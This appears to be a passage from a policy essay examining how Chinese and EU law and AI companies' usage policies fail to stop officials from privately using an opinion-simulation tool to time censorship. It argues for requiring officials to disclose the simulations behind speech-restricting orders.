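In China, interim measures from 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover organisations that use such technology internally. A propaganda office would therefore not need an assessment for a private simulator, although a public chatbot that let citizens simulate a protest might need one. The assessments also help the state control what the public sees, so they are a poor safeguard against the state.

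AI companies' policies can apply where the law doesn't. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and election interference. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibited influence operations on behalf of states, and analysing content to help a government censor it. OpenAI's rule is broad enough that a political party might break it by running a simulated focus group that Novelli and colleagues would allow. But a company can enforce its policy only if it notices the violation, which is difficult because a simulation of angry parents looks much the same on its servers whether a researcher or a propagandist is running it.

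### An official who wants to suppress criticism

Suppose a regional official wants parents to stop complaining about the spoiled pork, and national law allows officials to have posts removed during a "public order incident". The official runs IntervenSim on an office computer and learns that blocking the story on day two would reduce attention the most. None of these rules prevents the official from using the forecast:

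| Rule | Why it does not apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | the simulator advises the official and never interacts with parents |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | the forecast concerns neither an election nor an identifiable person |
| Digital Services Act | it regulates the platform and some features of removal orders, not how the official chose the day |
| China's security assessments | the official does not offer the simulator to the public |
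| AI companies' usage policies | the model runs privately, so the company can't see what the official is doing |

The ban on manipulation comes closest to applying. If parents missed a warning about symptoms because of the block and a child became seriously ill, the harm would be significant, but the removal order would have caused it, and no AI system would have deceived the parents. The Digital Services Act requires removal orders to state their legal basis and reasons, but the official could cite public order and not mention the simulation.

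The removal order may still be unlawful in countries where courts are willing to enforce protections for free speech. A court could more easily judge the official's motive if it knew about the simulation. Legislators could therefore turn part of Luo and colleagues' accountability precondition into law by requiring officials to disclose the simulations behind any order that restricts speech, including the options they compared and the score they used to rank them. If the official had ranked the options by how much they reduced attention, the record would be evidence that the aim was to silence criticism. A government determined to suppress criticism would be unlikely to pass such a law, so the law would help most where courts are already independent.
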